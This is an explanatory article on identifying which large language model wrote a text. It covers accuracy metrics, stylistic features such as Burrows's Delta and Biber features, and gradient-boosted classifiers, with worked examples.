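# Identifying which large language model wrote a text: stylistic features, classifiers and accuracy

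## The attribution task and how its accuracy is scored

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, do not all write alike. Attribution is the task of identifying which model, or family of models, produced a given text. An investigator may need it to trace a harmful text to the company whose model generated it, and a developer may need it to check a suspicion that a competitor has trained a new model on the developer's outputs.

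*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reproduces answers from ChatGPT and Claude to a question about word-of-mouth marketing. Both make the point "Deliver Exceptional Service". ChatGPT follows it with a full sentence on consistent excellence as the foundation of this kind of marketing, while Claude adds only short fragments about exceeding expectations and focusing on quality. The two differ similarly in a recipe, where ChatGPT gave the package size in ounces and added a remark in brackets about the tonic water, while Claude just listed tonic water. Someone who had read a few dozen answers from each might well guess which chatbot wrote which. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into classes, uses statistics to make the same judgement. The one in this study identified the right source among five chatbots for 97.1% of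 texts.

Attribution differs from detection, which determines only whether a person or a machine wrote a text. It also differs from watermarking because it works from the text as it stands, without a deliberately embedded mark. *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Chen and Shu, 2024) describes a well-known watermarking scheme in which the model splits its vocabulary into "green" and "red" lists before each word, using a random-number generator seeded by the preceding word, and then favours green words. Anyone who knows the generator can later count the green words to check for the mark. But the scheme needs access to the model's internal word scores, and *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that it helps only where the provider chooses to embed a mark.

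### Why models write differently

Nearly all large language models use the same kind of neural network (the transformer), and all learn by predicting the next word of existing text. Their training data also overlap heavily, with most models trained on Wikipedia and large scrapes of the web. Given these similarities, one might expect the models to sound the same.

Given the words so far, a model assigns a probability to every possible next word and then draws one, and these probabilities differ between models. Suppose one chatbot opens 20% of its answers with "Certainly" and another only 1% (the numbers are invented). An answer with that opening is then twenty times as likely from the first chatbot as from the second. A single word is weak evidence, but a 300-word answer contains hundreds of such choices, and the small differences between models add up to stronger evidence.

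Developers shift these probabilities when they choose the training texts, and again in the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, where the model learns from example answers. Sun and colleagues tested the effect of the example answers. When they trained Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2 on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, the accuracy with which a classifier could tell the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing gives 50%. They also trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and the classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time. So example answers can nearly erase a difference between two models or create one. They don't account for all the differences, since models that never went through the assistant stage also differ, though less sharply.

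The rule a model uses to pick words from its probabilities can also leave traces in the text, though apparently fewer than it once did. In *Reverse Engineering Configurations of Neural Text Generation Models*, Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020) generated news articles with Grover, an early news-writing model, while varying the cut-off below which it ignores unlikely words. Their best classifiers identified which of three cut-offs had been used for 55% of articles when the settings were close together and 70% when they were further apart, against 33% by guessing. Sun and colleagues compared four word-picking rules on Llama 3.1 and never exceeded 59.6% accuracy in telling two of them apart. Assistant training may be the reason, because a cut-off would remove little if that training concentrates most of the probability on a few words.

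### Variants of the task

Ko and colleagues define the task formally. The candidates are K model families, M₁ to M_K, and each family is a set of models. The GPT family, for example, contains GPT-3, GPT-6 and the versions between them. A model produces a text y under a condition g, which stands for the prompt, the subject and anything else that affected the writing. The task is to identify the model's family from y, whatever g is.

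A stricter version of the task is to name the exact model. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, show how much the score depends on how specific the answer must be. They collected texts by 34 models from 11 developers and asked several leading chatbots to name the source of each. In a single set of answers, the most accurate chatbot, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, got the developer right for 59.9% of the texts, the product line (Claude Opus, for example) for 41.0%, and the exact version for 10.7%.

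The candidate list is the set of models a classifier must choose from. In closed-set attribution, the true source is always on the list. *A Survey of AI-generated Text Forensic Systems* (2024) frames this task as a function that takes a text and returns one of k labels. In open-set attribution, the true source may be missing from the list. A closed-set classifier has no "none of these" label, so it will name a candidate even when the text came from a model that isn't on the list.

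Researchers also have to decide whether to include "human" in the list of candidate authors. Huang and colleagues explain that those who do usually treat all human writers as one class, because people vary in style much more than models do. A few studies list individual people instead, including one with seven human authors and three models.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Suppose a classifier receives 300 texts, 100 each from models A, B and C. The table below uses invented numbers to show how many of each model's texts the classifier attributed to A, B and C. Researchers call the nine counts in the middle a confusion matrix.

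| True source | Answer: A | Answer: B | Answer: C | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 6 | 4 | 90% |
| B | 6 | 64 | 30 | 64% |
| C | 4 | 10 | 86 | 86% |
| **Precision** | 90% | 80% | 72% | |

Accuracy is the share of all texts that the classifier got right. The right answers lie on the diagonal, so accuracy is (90 + 64 + 86) / 300, or 80%.

Recall uses one row at a time. Of the 100 texts from B, the classifier recognised 64, so recall for B is 64%. Precision uses one column. The classifier answered "B" 80 times and was right 64 times, so precision for B is 80%. The two measures can differ quite a lot. This classifier misses 36 of B's texts, mostly by mistaking them for C's, but it is usually right when it answers "B". For C, recall is higher than precision.

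F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number, 2PR / (P + R). For B, it is 0.71. When precision and recall differ, F1 is closer to the lower of the two. A classifier that answered "B" every time would have perfect recall for B but a precision of one third, so its F1 would be only 0.5. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores over all classes, here 0.80.

In a balanced test, with equally many texts from each source, accuracy equals the average recall. With m texts from each of K sources, dividing the total number of correct answers by Km is the same as dividing each source's correct answers by m and averaging the K results. In the example above, the average of 90, 64 and 86 is 80. The equality no longer holds when the test is unbalanced. If the same classifier receives 800 texts from A and 100 each from B and C, its accuracy rises to 87%, although it recognises each source no better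 than before. Its precision for C drops from 72% to 58%, because it mislabels more of A's texts as C. This dependence on base rates matters a great deal in real cases.

Because accuracy is linked to average recall, an easy class inflates the overall figure. Tay and colleagues used a small neural network to tell three sizes of Grover apart, with 43.7% accuracy. When they added human articles as a fourth class, accuracy rose to 58.6%, even though there were more classes to choose from. The classifiers identified the human articles more than 90% of the time. Three classes at 44% and one at 95% average 57%, so nearly all of the gain came from the human class rather than from better separation of the Grover models.

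### Chance levels

An accuracy figure means little without the chance level, the score that blind guessing would get. With K equally common candidates it is 1/K.

Sun and colleagues report 59.8% accuracy in two different tests. In the test with the two models trained on the same ChatGPT dialogues, chance is 50%, so the classifier did little better than guessing. In the test with four sizes of Qwen2.5, chance is 25%, so the same accuracy is more than double what guessing would achieve.

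An accuracy of 90% is a weaker result with two candidate models than with ten, because random guessing would be right 50% of the time with two and 10% with ten. The formula (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance) adjusts for this by measuring how far the classifier has moved from guessing towards perfect accuracy. It gives 80% for two candidates and 89% for ten. This probably still understates the gap, because with ten candidates the classifier has to rule out nine others at once.

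Suppose a classifier choosing among ten models ranks the true source above any single rival with probability p. If its comparisons with the nine rivals are independent, its ten-way accuracy is p⁹. A p of 90% gives a ten-way accuracy of 39%, and a ten-way accuracy of 90% requires a p of almost 99%. Real comparisons are not independent, so the formula is only approximate.

*MultiGhostBench* (2026) lists datasets with between five and twenty candidate models, so chance accuracy ranges from 20% down to 5%. Accuracy also depends on which models are candidates. Sun and colleagues' classifier distinguished five chatbots from different companies far more accurately than four sizes of Qwen.

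### Training texts and test texts

A classifier can memorise the texts it learned from, so researchers score it on texts they held back. Sun and colleagues collected 11,000 texts per model, trained on 10,000 and scored on the other 1,000. Many studies split their texts into a training set, a small validation set for choosing settings such as when to stop training, and a test set for the final score.

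How the texts are produced matters more than the exact ratio. If one model wrote about cooking and another about law, a classifier could score well by learning the subjects, so researchers give every model the same prompts. Ko and colleagues did this for MAABench, their benchmark of five model families. They also aimed for texts of 90 to 220 words and dropped any prompt for which a family's text failed their filter, which makes length less of a clue to the source. Researchers can also keep all the answers to a prompt together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the classifier may be tested on a story that also appeared in training.

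Even a careful split of this kind measures accuracy only on the types of text and model versions in the training data. Measuring accuracy on other types of text or other model versions requires a separate test.

### Origins

The methods come from the study of human authors. In the late nineteenth century Thomas Mendenhall compared word lengths in Shakespeare, Marlowe and Bacon, and in 1963 Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used word counts to attribute the disputed Federalist Papers. Mikros (2025) explains in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* that such work assumes each person has an idiolect, a fairly stable and distinctive way of using language. Very common words like "the" and "of" are good evidence of an idiolect because writers choose them without thinking. John Burrows's Delta measure, from 2002, compares how often two texts use these words. It scores each word by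 how many standard deviations its frequency in a text is above or below the average, then averages the absolute differences between the two texts' scores. The candidate with the smallest average difference is the most likely author.

Around 2020 researchers began to treat language models as candidate authors. In *Authorship Attribution for Neural Text Generation*, Uchendu, Le and colleagues gave news headlines to eight text generators and added the journalists' own articles as a ninth class. Their best classifier was a random forest, a vote among many decision trees, which used readability scores and counts of word types and reached an average F1 of 0.90. The score was high partly because the generators were crude. One of them, XLM, averaged 441 words in about four sentences, so counting full stops would help a lot in identifying it, and word count and full stops were among the most useful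 features. Munir and colleagues (2021), in *Through the Looking Glass*, later traced texts from fine-tuned models, which have been trained further for a particular purpose, back to the parent model.

*TURINGBENCH* (Uchendu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) followed as the first large benchmark. It covered 19 generators plus human writers, so the chance level was 5%. The generators were also harder to tell apart, since they included five versions of GPT-2 and three of Grover. A random forest on word frequencies scored 61.5%. The best result, 81.7%, came from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that the team trained further on the task. By the rough rule for pairs, this result is slightly stronger than the earlier 0.90 despite being lower, at about 98.9% per rival against 98.7%.

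## Turning a text into vocabulary, part-of-speech and dependency features

A classifier works on numbers, so the first step is to turn the text into a list of numbers called features, such as the share of words that are nouns. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about diabetes with this invented sentence: "Regular exercise improves the control of blood sugar, reducing the risk of complications."

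Software first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words and punctuation marks. There are 15 here: 13 words, a comma and a full stop. A tagger then gives every token a part-of-speech tag, its grammatical class. Finally, a parser links each token to the word it depends on (its head) and labels the link with a dependency relation, such as "subject". Free programs such as spaCy do all of this in one go. The result should look like this:

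| Token | Tag | Relation | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | JJ (adjective) | amod (adjective modifying a noun) | exercise |
| exercise | NN (singular noun) | nsubj (subject) | improves |
| improves | VBZ (present-tense verb in -s) | ROOT (main verb) | none |
| the | DT (determiner) | det (determiner) | control |
| control | NN | dobj (direct object) | improves |
| of | IN (preposition) | prep (preposition) | control |
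| blood | NN | compound (part of a compound noun) | sugar |
| sugar | NN | pobj (object of a preposition) | of |
| , | punctuation | punct | improves |
| reducing | VBG (verb in -ing) | advcl (adverbial clause) | improves |
| the | DT | det | risk |
| risk | NN | dobj | reducing |
| of | IN | prep | risk |
| complications | NNS (plural noun) | pobj | of |
| . | punctuation | punct | improves |

The rest is counting. The sentence has 13 words, 11 of them distinct, because "the" and "of" occur twice. Each of those two makes up 15% of the words. Five of the 15 tokens are singular nouns (33%), two are determiners (13%), two are prepositions (13%) and one is an adjective (7%). Direct objects make up 13% of the relations and subjects 7%. There are no past-tense verbs. Written out in that order, the list begins:

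(13, 11, 0.15, 0.15, 0.33, 0.13, 0.13, 0.07, 0.13, 0.07, 0, …)

A text with no past-tense verbs still gets a zero for that feature, because a classifier compares texts position by position and every text must have the same features in the same order. A full set of features may contain dozens or thousands of numbers.

### Vocabulary measures and text length

The type-token ratio is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words, which is 11/13 or 0.85 for the diabetes sentence. The ratio depends heavily on the text's length as well as on how rich the model's vocabulary is. As a text grows, its count of distinct words rises but its type-token ratio falls, because words like "the" and "of" recur.

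*LLMbench* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing chatbots' answers, reports two answers to the same prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash used 186 distinct words out of 322 (58%), and GPT-4o used 164 out of 262 (63%). The difference in length could explain both Gemini's higher count and GPT-4o's higher ratio.

The same problem affects much larger studies. Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs*, collected about three million texts, nearly all of them from 12 models. GPT-4 had the highest share of unique words, at 86.4%, and Llama 3 70B had the lowest of any model, at 60.6%. But the settings capped GPT-4's answers at 250 tokens (here, the pieces of words a model generates) and Llama's at 512, so shorter texts probably explain part of GPT-4's lead. Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, gave several models the same essay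 prompts and found that the terse GPT-3.5 ranked near the top on type-token ratio and near the bottom on vocabulary size. They attribute such rankings largely to length. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) omits the ratio for this reason.

One remedy is the moving-average type-token ratio, which averages the ratios for overlapping windows of 100 words (words 1 to 100, then 2 to 101, and so on). Because all the windows are the same length, the total length of the text no longer matters. The text must be longer than the window, though, which is a problem for short chatbot answers.

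Rates avoid the drift because they divide by length. Lexical density is the share of words that are content words (nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs). In the diabetes sentence it is 9/13, or 69%. The other four words are function words, which mainly serve a grammatical purpose, and researchers usually record a separate rate for each common one. Terms vary between studies. The "density" in Rosenfeld and Lazebnik's *Whose LLM is it Anyway?* (2024), for instance, is a vocabulary measure that accounts for the number of answers.

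Rates are still noisy in short texts. If a model uses "the" for 5% of its words, a 200-word answer should contain about ten, but it could easily contain anywhere from seven to thirteen, a rate of 3.5% to 6.5%. With 5,000 words, the corresponding range is about 4.7% to 5.3%. These figures assume that each word is drawn independently, which is only roughly true.

Some habits differ enough between models to show up even in a short text. In essays on health misinformation, Rudnicka and Juzek counted contractions such as "don't" and "it's". Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 30,600 per million words and GPT-5.4 Mini about 1,200, so a 200-word text would have about six from Claude and usually none from GPT. When two models use contractions at similar rates, the type of contraction can help tell them apart. Gemini 3 Flash used about 1,600 per million words, close to GPT-5.4 Mini's rate, but almost nine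 in ten of Gemini's were negations like "don't", compared with about six in ten of GPT's.

Word counts ignore word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have identical vocabulary features. Word counts also depend on the topic, since any model that writes about diabetes will use "insulin" a lot.

### Characteristic words and phrases

A researcher can search for the words that set a model apart instead of choosing them in advance. Karolina Rudnicka, a linguist at the University of Gdańsk, did this with three-word phrases in *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style* (Scientific American, 2025). She used hundreds of short texts on diabetes by ChatGPT and Gemini, all of nearly the same length. ChatGPT's frequent phrases included "individuals with diabetes" and "blood glucose levels". Gemini wrote "blood glucose levels" only once but "high blood sugar" 158 times,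 against 25 for ChatGPT. Overall, ChatGPT used "glucose" more than twice as often as "sugar", and Gemini did the opposite.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) puts a number on such preferences. For a word or phrase w and a model m,

PMI(w, m) = log₂ [ P(w | m) / P(w) ]

where P(w | m) is the frequency of w in the model's own texts and P(w) is its frequency in all the models' texts together. A PMI of 0 means the model uses the phrase at the average rate, and each additional point means a doubling. If Rudnicka's two collections contain equally many words, "high blood sugar" is 1.73 times as frequent in Gemini's texts as in the combined collection, so its PMI is 0.79 for Gemini. For ChatGPT it is −1.87.

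PMI overrates rare phrases. Suppose Gemini used a phrase once and ChatGPT never did. The phrase's frequency in Gemini's texts is twice its combined frequency, which gives a PMI of 1. That is higher than the PMI of "high blood sugar", which occurred 158 times. Researchers therefore often ignore phrases below a minimum count.

Another solution is to rank phrases by how certain the difference is. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) does this for two-word phrases in 145,090 texts. The method first adds imaginary occurrences of each phrase to one model's texts and to all the other models' texts, in proportion to how common the phrase is overall. It then takes the difference between the logarithms of the phrase's odds in the two groups and divides it by its standard error. Adding half an occurrence to each side instead, for simplicity, gives "high blood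 sugar" a score of about 8.6 on Rudnicka's counts, and the phrase that Gemini used once a score of 0.7.

The top phrases in that study give a fair impression of how the models write. GLM-4's included "beautifully captures" and "resonates deeply", while Gemma 4's included "just fancy" and "stop trying". But the highest-scoring phrase for OpenAI's gpt-oss was "merkle root", a cryptography term that partly reflects what the model was writing about.

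A single odd text can also distort the ranking. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) found that one version of Llama 3 used the name "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because one text repeated it 308 times. Counting the texts that contain a word, rather than its occurrences, guards against this. By that count, "tapestry" is characteristic of GPT-4o, which used it in 23% of its texts. But the word is missing from the other 77%, and such gaps are the main weakness of characteristic words when there is only one text to attribute. Anyone who knows which words are characteristic can also edit them out.

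Classifiers built on whole vocabularies partly avoid this problem by using thousands of word counts at once, often with TF-IDF weighting, which reduces the influence of words that occur in many documents.

### Tags, tag sequences and dependency relations

Part-of-speech features keep each word's grammatical class and discard the word itself. The share of nouns is the same whether a model writes "glucose" or "sugar", so tag shares depend less on the subject than word counts do. They still depend on the kind of text. Recipes, for example, are full of numbers and commands whichever model writes them.

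Tag shares don't capture word order, but tag n-grams capture some of it. In the diabetes sentence, "the control of" and "the risk of" have different nouns but the same tag sequence, DT NN IN, which accounts for two of the sentence's 13 overlapping triples. "The price of" in an economics text has the same sequence, so a model that often uses such noun phrases will produce many of these triples on any subject.

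Counting sequences of tags makes the feature list much longer. With about 45 tags, there are roughly 2,000 possible pairs and 91,000 possible triples. A 200-word answer contains only about 200 triples, so nearly all of those features will be zero. Researchers therefore tend to keep only the frequent sequences.

Dependency relations record what a word does in its sentence, which tags and tag n-grams do not. "Reducing" has the tag VBG in all three of these sentences: "Exercise is reducing the risk", "Reducing the risk takes effort" and "Exercise helps, reducing the risk". Its dependency relation differs in each, because it is the main verb in the first, part of the subject in the second, and the start of an added clause in the third.

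*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared scientific texts with versions paraphrased by a language model and found that punctuation and dependency features, such as adverbial clauses, strongly influenced its classifiers. The paper tested detection rather than attribution, so it doesn't prove that the same features separate one model from another.

The shares of each dependency relation in a text leave out most of its parse tree. They show how common adverbial clauses are, for example, but not how deeply the clauses nest or how far a verb is from its subject.

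### Biber features

In the 1980s the linguist Douglas Biber drew up a set of features for comparing types of text, such as conversation and academic prose. Many combine a tag with a relation or a list of words. A verb in -ing that heads an adverbial clause, like "reducing" in the diabetes sentence, counts as a present participial clause. The software finds nominalisations, which are nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, by endings such as -tion and -ness. Other features include passives that don't name who acted ("the task was done"), hedges ("almost"), and downtoners ("barely", "slightly").

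*pseudobibeR* (Brown and Reinhart, 2024) is free software that computes 67 such features, most as rates per 1,000 tokens. The diabetes sentence has one participial clause and one nominalisation ("complications") in 15 tokens, so each has a rate of 67 per 1,000. For the type-token ratio, the software normally uses the moving average, but it switches to the plain ratio if any text has fewer than 200 tokens. Many chatbot answers are that short, so their ratios again depend on text length.

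Reinhart and colleagues used 66 of these features to compare human and model writing. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 human texts, ranging from academic articles to film scripts. They gave the first passage to six models, instructed each to write 500 more words in the same style, and compared the results with the second passage. The models were GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o Mini, and four versions of Meta's Llama 3. The Llama models came in two sizes, each with a base version, which had no assistant training, and an instruction-tuned version, which did. After removing refusals and unusable answers, the team had 8,290 texts with continuations from all six models.

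GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as the human writers, nominalisations 2.1 times as often, and passives without an actor about half as often. The instruction-tuned Llama models also used more participial clauses and nominalisations than people, so those features are better at separating tuned models from people than from each other. Other features distinguish the two families. Both GPT-4o models joined main clauses with "and" less often than people and used more downtoners, while all four Llama models did the opposite.

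The base Llama models, by contrast, used most features at close to human rates. Base and tuned versions share the same original training, so the tuning must have produced most of the difference. This fits Sun and colleagues' results on assistant training. Developers don't publish enough about their tuning to show which choices matter.

A random forest classified each text as the work of one of the six models or the human author. It was right 66% of the time, against 14% by guessing. Most errors were between two sizes of the same kind of model, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. A classifier that always recognised human texts and always found the right pair of models, but guessed at random between the two sizes, would score 57%. The random forest did somewhat better despite making other errors too, so the sizes must differ a little in style. But the features distinguish a model's family, and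 whether it has been instruction-tuned, far better than its size.

These models date from 2024. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models from 2025 wrote news text with less varied grammar and vocabulary than older ones. If a model varies less, each of its texts should be closer to its average style and easier to recognise, unless the models have also become more like each other.

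Biber chose his features to compare kinds of human writing, and they leave out some obvious chatbot habits, such as using dashes, bullet points and favourite words like "tapestry".

### Burrows's Delta

Burrows's Delta needs no tagger or parser, only the frequencies of the most common words. Its score for each word is a z-score. For a word with frequency f in a text, this is

z = (f − μ) / σ

where μ is the word's mean frequency across the whole collection and σ its standard deviation. Over n words, the mean absolute difference between texts A and B is then

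Δ(A, B) = (1/n) × Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

The table works this through for three function words, with invented frequencies in per cent and z-scores in brackets.

| Word | Mean | Standard deviation | Disputed text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5.5 (0.5) | 6.0 (1.0) | 4.5 (−0.5) |
| of | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 (1.0) | 3.4 (0.8) | 2.6 (−0.8) |
| it | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 (−1.0) | 0.9 (−0.5) | 1.3 (1.5) |

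The distance to model A is (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.40, and the distance to model B is (1.0 + 1.8 + 2.5) / 3 = 1.77. Delta therefore attributes the text to model A.

The mean cancels out in the subtraction, leaving the difference in frequency divided by σ. Words whose frequency varies little between texts therefore count for more, as Pronin and Kazartsev (2026) point out in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*. The disputed text and model B differ by one percentage point on "the" and half a point on "it", but the gap on "it" adds two and a half times as much to the distance because the frequency of "it" normally varies much less. The same arithmetic shows how much each word contributed, so an analyst can check whether the result depends on "it" or on a word tied to the text's subject.

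Real applications use the frequencies of a hundred or more words. Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding and explaining Delta measures for authorship attribution*, found that the pattern of deviations from average frequency across the most frequent words distinguishes an author, rather than the size of the deviations or a few particular words.

Rudnicka used Delta to test whether ChatGPT and Gemini write like two different authors, and found that a sample from each was much closer to its own model's texts. A random tenth of the ChatGPT texts on diabetes had a distance of 0.92 to the whole ChatGPT collection and 1.49 to the Gemini collection. A random tenth of the Gemini texts had a distance of 0.84 to the Gemini collection and 1.45 to the ChatGPT collection.

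This comparison slightly understates the distance between each sample and its own reference collection, because the sample makes up a tenth of that collection. Delta is proportional to the differences in frequency, and the overlap shrinks those by about 10%. Without the overlap, the distances of 0.92 and 0.84 would be roughly 1.02 and 0.93, still far below 1.49 and 1.45.

More seriously, each sample pooled dozens of texts, so the result shows that the two chatbots had different average styles on this subject, but not that Delta could attribute a single answer. *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution*, a study of novels, lowers the minimum sample size from about 5,000 words to under 2,000, but only for texts with a clear authorial signal. A chatbot's answer is often a tenth of that length.

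Delta also assumes that each word's frequency is independent of the others. Stein and Argamon's *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta* calls this assumption false but perhaps a reasonable approximation. It also concludes that Delta is suitable only for comparing documents of the same type. A model's emails may use "you" far more than its encyclopedia entries, and Delta would treat that difference as a sign of different authors.

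### Tagger errors and markdown

Grammatical counts include any mistakes made by the software that produced them. In the diabetes sentence, a parser might attach "reducing" to "control" instead of "improves". The Biber software would then record a clause that modifies a noun, as in "the event causing this decline", and leave it out of the count of participial clauses. Brown and Reinhart warn that irregular spelling and unusual punctuation are likely to make the results unreliable.

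If such errors are equally common in every model's texts, they mostly add noise. Errors that depend on formatting are a bigger problem, because models format their texts differently. Chatbots often write in markdown, a plain-text code that marks bold type with asterisks and headings with hash signs. If the chatbot had made the diabetes sentence a bullet point, with "Regular exercise" in bold, it would have added a hyphen and four asterisks. If the software treats each symbol as a token, the token count rises from 15 to 20, and the share of singular nouns drops from 33% to 25% although no word has changed. Headings can also cause errors, because they often have no verb for the parser to use as the root, and the software can treat several bullet points without full stops as one long sentence.

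Rudnicka and Juzek stripped the markdown before analysing word frequencies. This is usually safer for grammatical features too, and the asterisks and bullets can still serve as separate layout features. If the markdown stays in, formatting may distort the grammatical features, and a classifier trained on them may misidentify the model behind an answer that someone has pasted into an email as plain text.

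Rudnicka and Juzek found eight different characters used as apostrophes in their models' texts. Ordinary search patterns missed some of the contractions, so they had to write a pattern that covered all eight characters. Without it, a model that used an unusual apostrophe would have seemed to avoid contractions.

Too much cleaning also distorts the features. Rosenfeld and Lazebnik report that coordinating conjunctions, such as "and" and "or", make up less than 1% of the tags for each of their three chatbots, but the matching dependency relation, which should cover nearly the same words, makes up 3.9% to 6.2%. The most likely explanation is that they removed very common words before tagging but not before parsing. Removing such words from the diabetes sentence deletes "the" and "of" twice each and raises the share of singular nouns from 33% to 45%. A classifier can still learn from such figures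 if every text is cleaned the same way, but they aren't comparable with noun shares from other studies.

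## Off-the-shelf classifiers on grammatical features

Once each text is a row of numbers, standard software can learn which rows belong to which model. For grammatical features, researchers often use gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) got good results from this method with little tuning. Other common classifiers they tried did about as well, so the choice of method probably matters less than the choice of features.

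### Gradient-boosted trees

A decision tree sorts texts with yes-or-no questions about their features. Each text ends up in a leaf of the tree, and each leaf has a score. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) describes a widely used version that adds up a text's scores from all the trees. When there are several candidate models, it calculates a separate total for each, so every round of training adds one tree per candidate. scikit-learn, another free library, works the same way.

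Suppose the training data are 300 answers, 100 each from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard (the counts are invented). Before the first round, the classifier gives every answer a probability of 1/3 for each model. The first tree for GPT-3.5 should improve the GPT-3.5 probabilities. An answer's error is the correct value (1 if GPT-3.5 wrote it, 0 if not) minus the current probability, so it is 2/3 for GPT-3.5's answers and −1/3 for the other 200.

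The software now tries out questions. One of them is whether singular nouns make up more than 30% of the words:

| More than 30% nouns? | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard | Sum of errors | Leaf score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0.75 |
| No | 40 | 60 | 80 | −20 | −0.50 |

For each leaf, XGBoost adds up the errors to get R and adds up p(1 − p) to get H, where p is each text's current probability. The score is then

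leaf score = R / (H + λ)

where λ is a constant that pulls scores towards zero, most strongly in leaves with few texts. Here p(1 − p) is 2/9 for every answer, so H is 26.7 for the 120 answers with many nouns and 40 for the other 180. With λ at zero for simplicity, the scores are 20/26.7 = 0.75 and −20/40 = −0.50.

To choose between questions, the software calculates how much each would reduce the overall error:

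gain = ½ [ R₁²/(H₁ + λ) + R₂²/(H₂ + λ) − R²/(H + λ) ] − γ

The subscripts stand for the two groups that the question creates, and the last term in the brackets covers all the texts together. The constant γ is a fixed penalty for each extra leaf, which stops the tree from adding questions that barely help. Before γ is subtracted, the gain is 12.5 for the 30% cut-off. A cut-off of 35% might pick out 20 answers by GPT-3.5, 10 by GPT-4 and none by Bard. That group is purer, with two thirds of its answers from GPT-3.5 instead of half, but the gain is only 8.3 because the other 270 answers remain almost unsorted.

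If the trees for GPT-4 and Bard use the same question, an answer with many nouns scores 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0 for GPT-4 and −0.75 for Bard. To turn these scores into probabilities, the software raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. That would give GPT-3.5 a probability of 59%, which is too high because it wrote only half of these answers. XGBoost therefore multiplies each new score by a learning rate. With a rate of 0.2, the probabilities become 38%, 33% and 28%, and later trees can refine them.

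In the second round, GPT-3.5's answers with few nouns have larger errors (0.70) than its answers with many nouns (0.62). The next tree therefore reduces the error most by correcting the answers with few nouns, perhaps with a question about direct objects. A tree can also include a second question within each group, which helps when a feature is informative only in combination with another. McGovern and colleagues used 90 rounds and trees up to eight questions deep. After the last round, the classifier's prediction is the model with the highest total.

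### Telling GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard apart

*Whose LLM is it Anyway?* (Rosenfeld and Lazebnik, posted in February 2024 and revised in August 2025) applies XGBoost to answers from three chatbots. The figures below are from the 2024 version. The questions come from HC3, which Guo, Zhang and colleagues built to compare ChatGPT's answers with people's in *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023). HC3's English part has five datasets, covering finance, medicine, general knowledge, computer science, and a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Rosenfeld and Lazebnik report drawing 1,000 questions at random from each dataset, along with HC3's GPT-3.5 answers. They then collected answers to the same questions from GPT-4 and Bard, for a total of 5,000 questions and 15,000 answers.

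Before training a classifier, they tested whether the chatbots differed on average. For vocabulary they used analysis of variance, which checks whether the averages are further apart than the variation within each group would explain, followed by Tukey's test on each pair of chatbots. For part-of-speech tags and dependency relations they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They added a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter as the number of comparisons grows. For sentiment they used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired answers. They treated p-values below 0.05 as significant.

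The table gives some of the results as percentages. The first five rows are shares of all tags, and the next three are shares of all dependency relations.

| Feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular nouns | 30.4 | 28.7 | 26.2 |
| Plural nouns | 16.2 | 13.5 | 12.7 |
| Singular proper nouns | 8.6 | 11.4 | 9.9 |
| Adjectives | 15.1 | 14.2 | 12.8 |
| Personal pronouns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
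| Auxiliary verbs | 5.1 | 5.0 | 8.1 |
| Direct objects | 5.1 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| Adverbial clauses | 2.2 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Positive sentiment | 53.8 | 53.3 | 53.2 |

All three chatbots differed significantly in their tags. Bard differed from both GPT models in its dependency relations, but the GPT models didn't differ significantly from each other (p = 0.13). Sentiment didn't differ significantly among the three (p = 0.284).

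Differences in averages of this size are weak evidence of which model wrote a single answer. The largest gap in the share of singular nouns is 4.2 percentage points, between GPT-3.5 and Bard. The answers average about 170 words, and at that length chance alone typically shifts the share by three or four points. A cut-off halfway between the two averages would sort only about 70% of their answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy would be lower if the share also varies with the topic, as it probably does.

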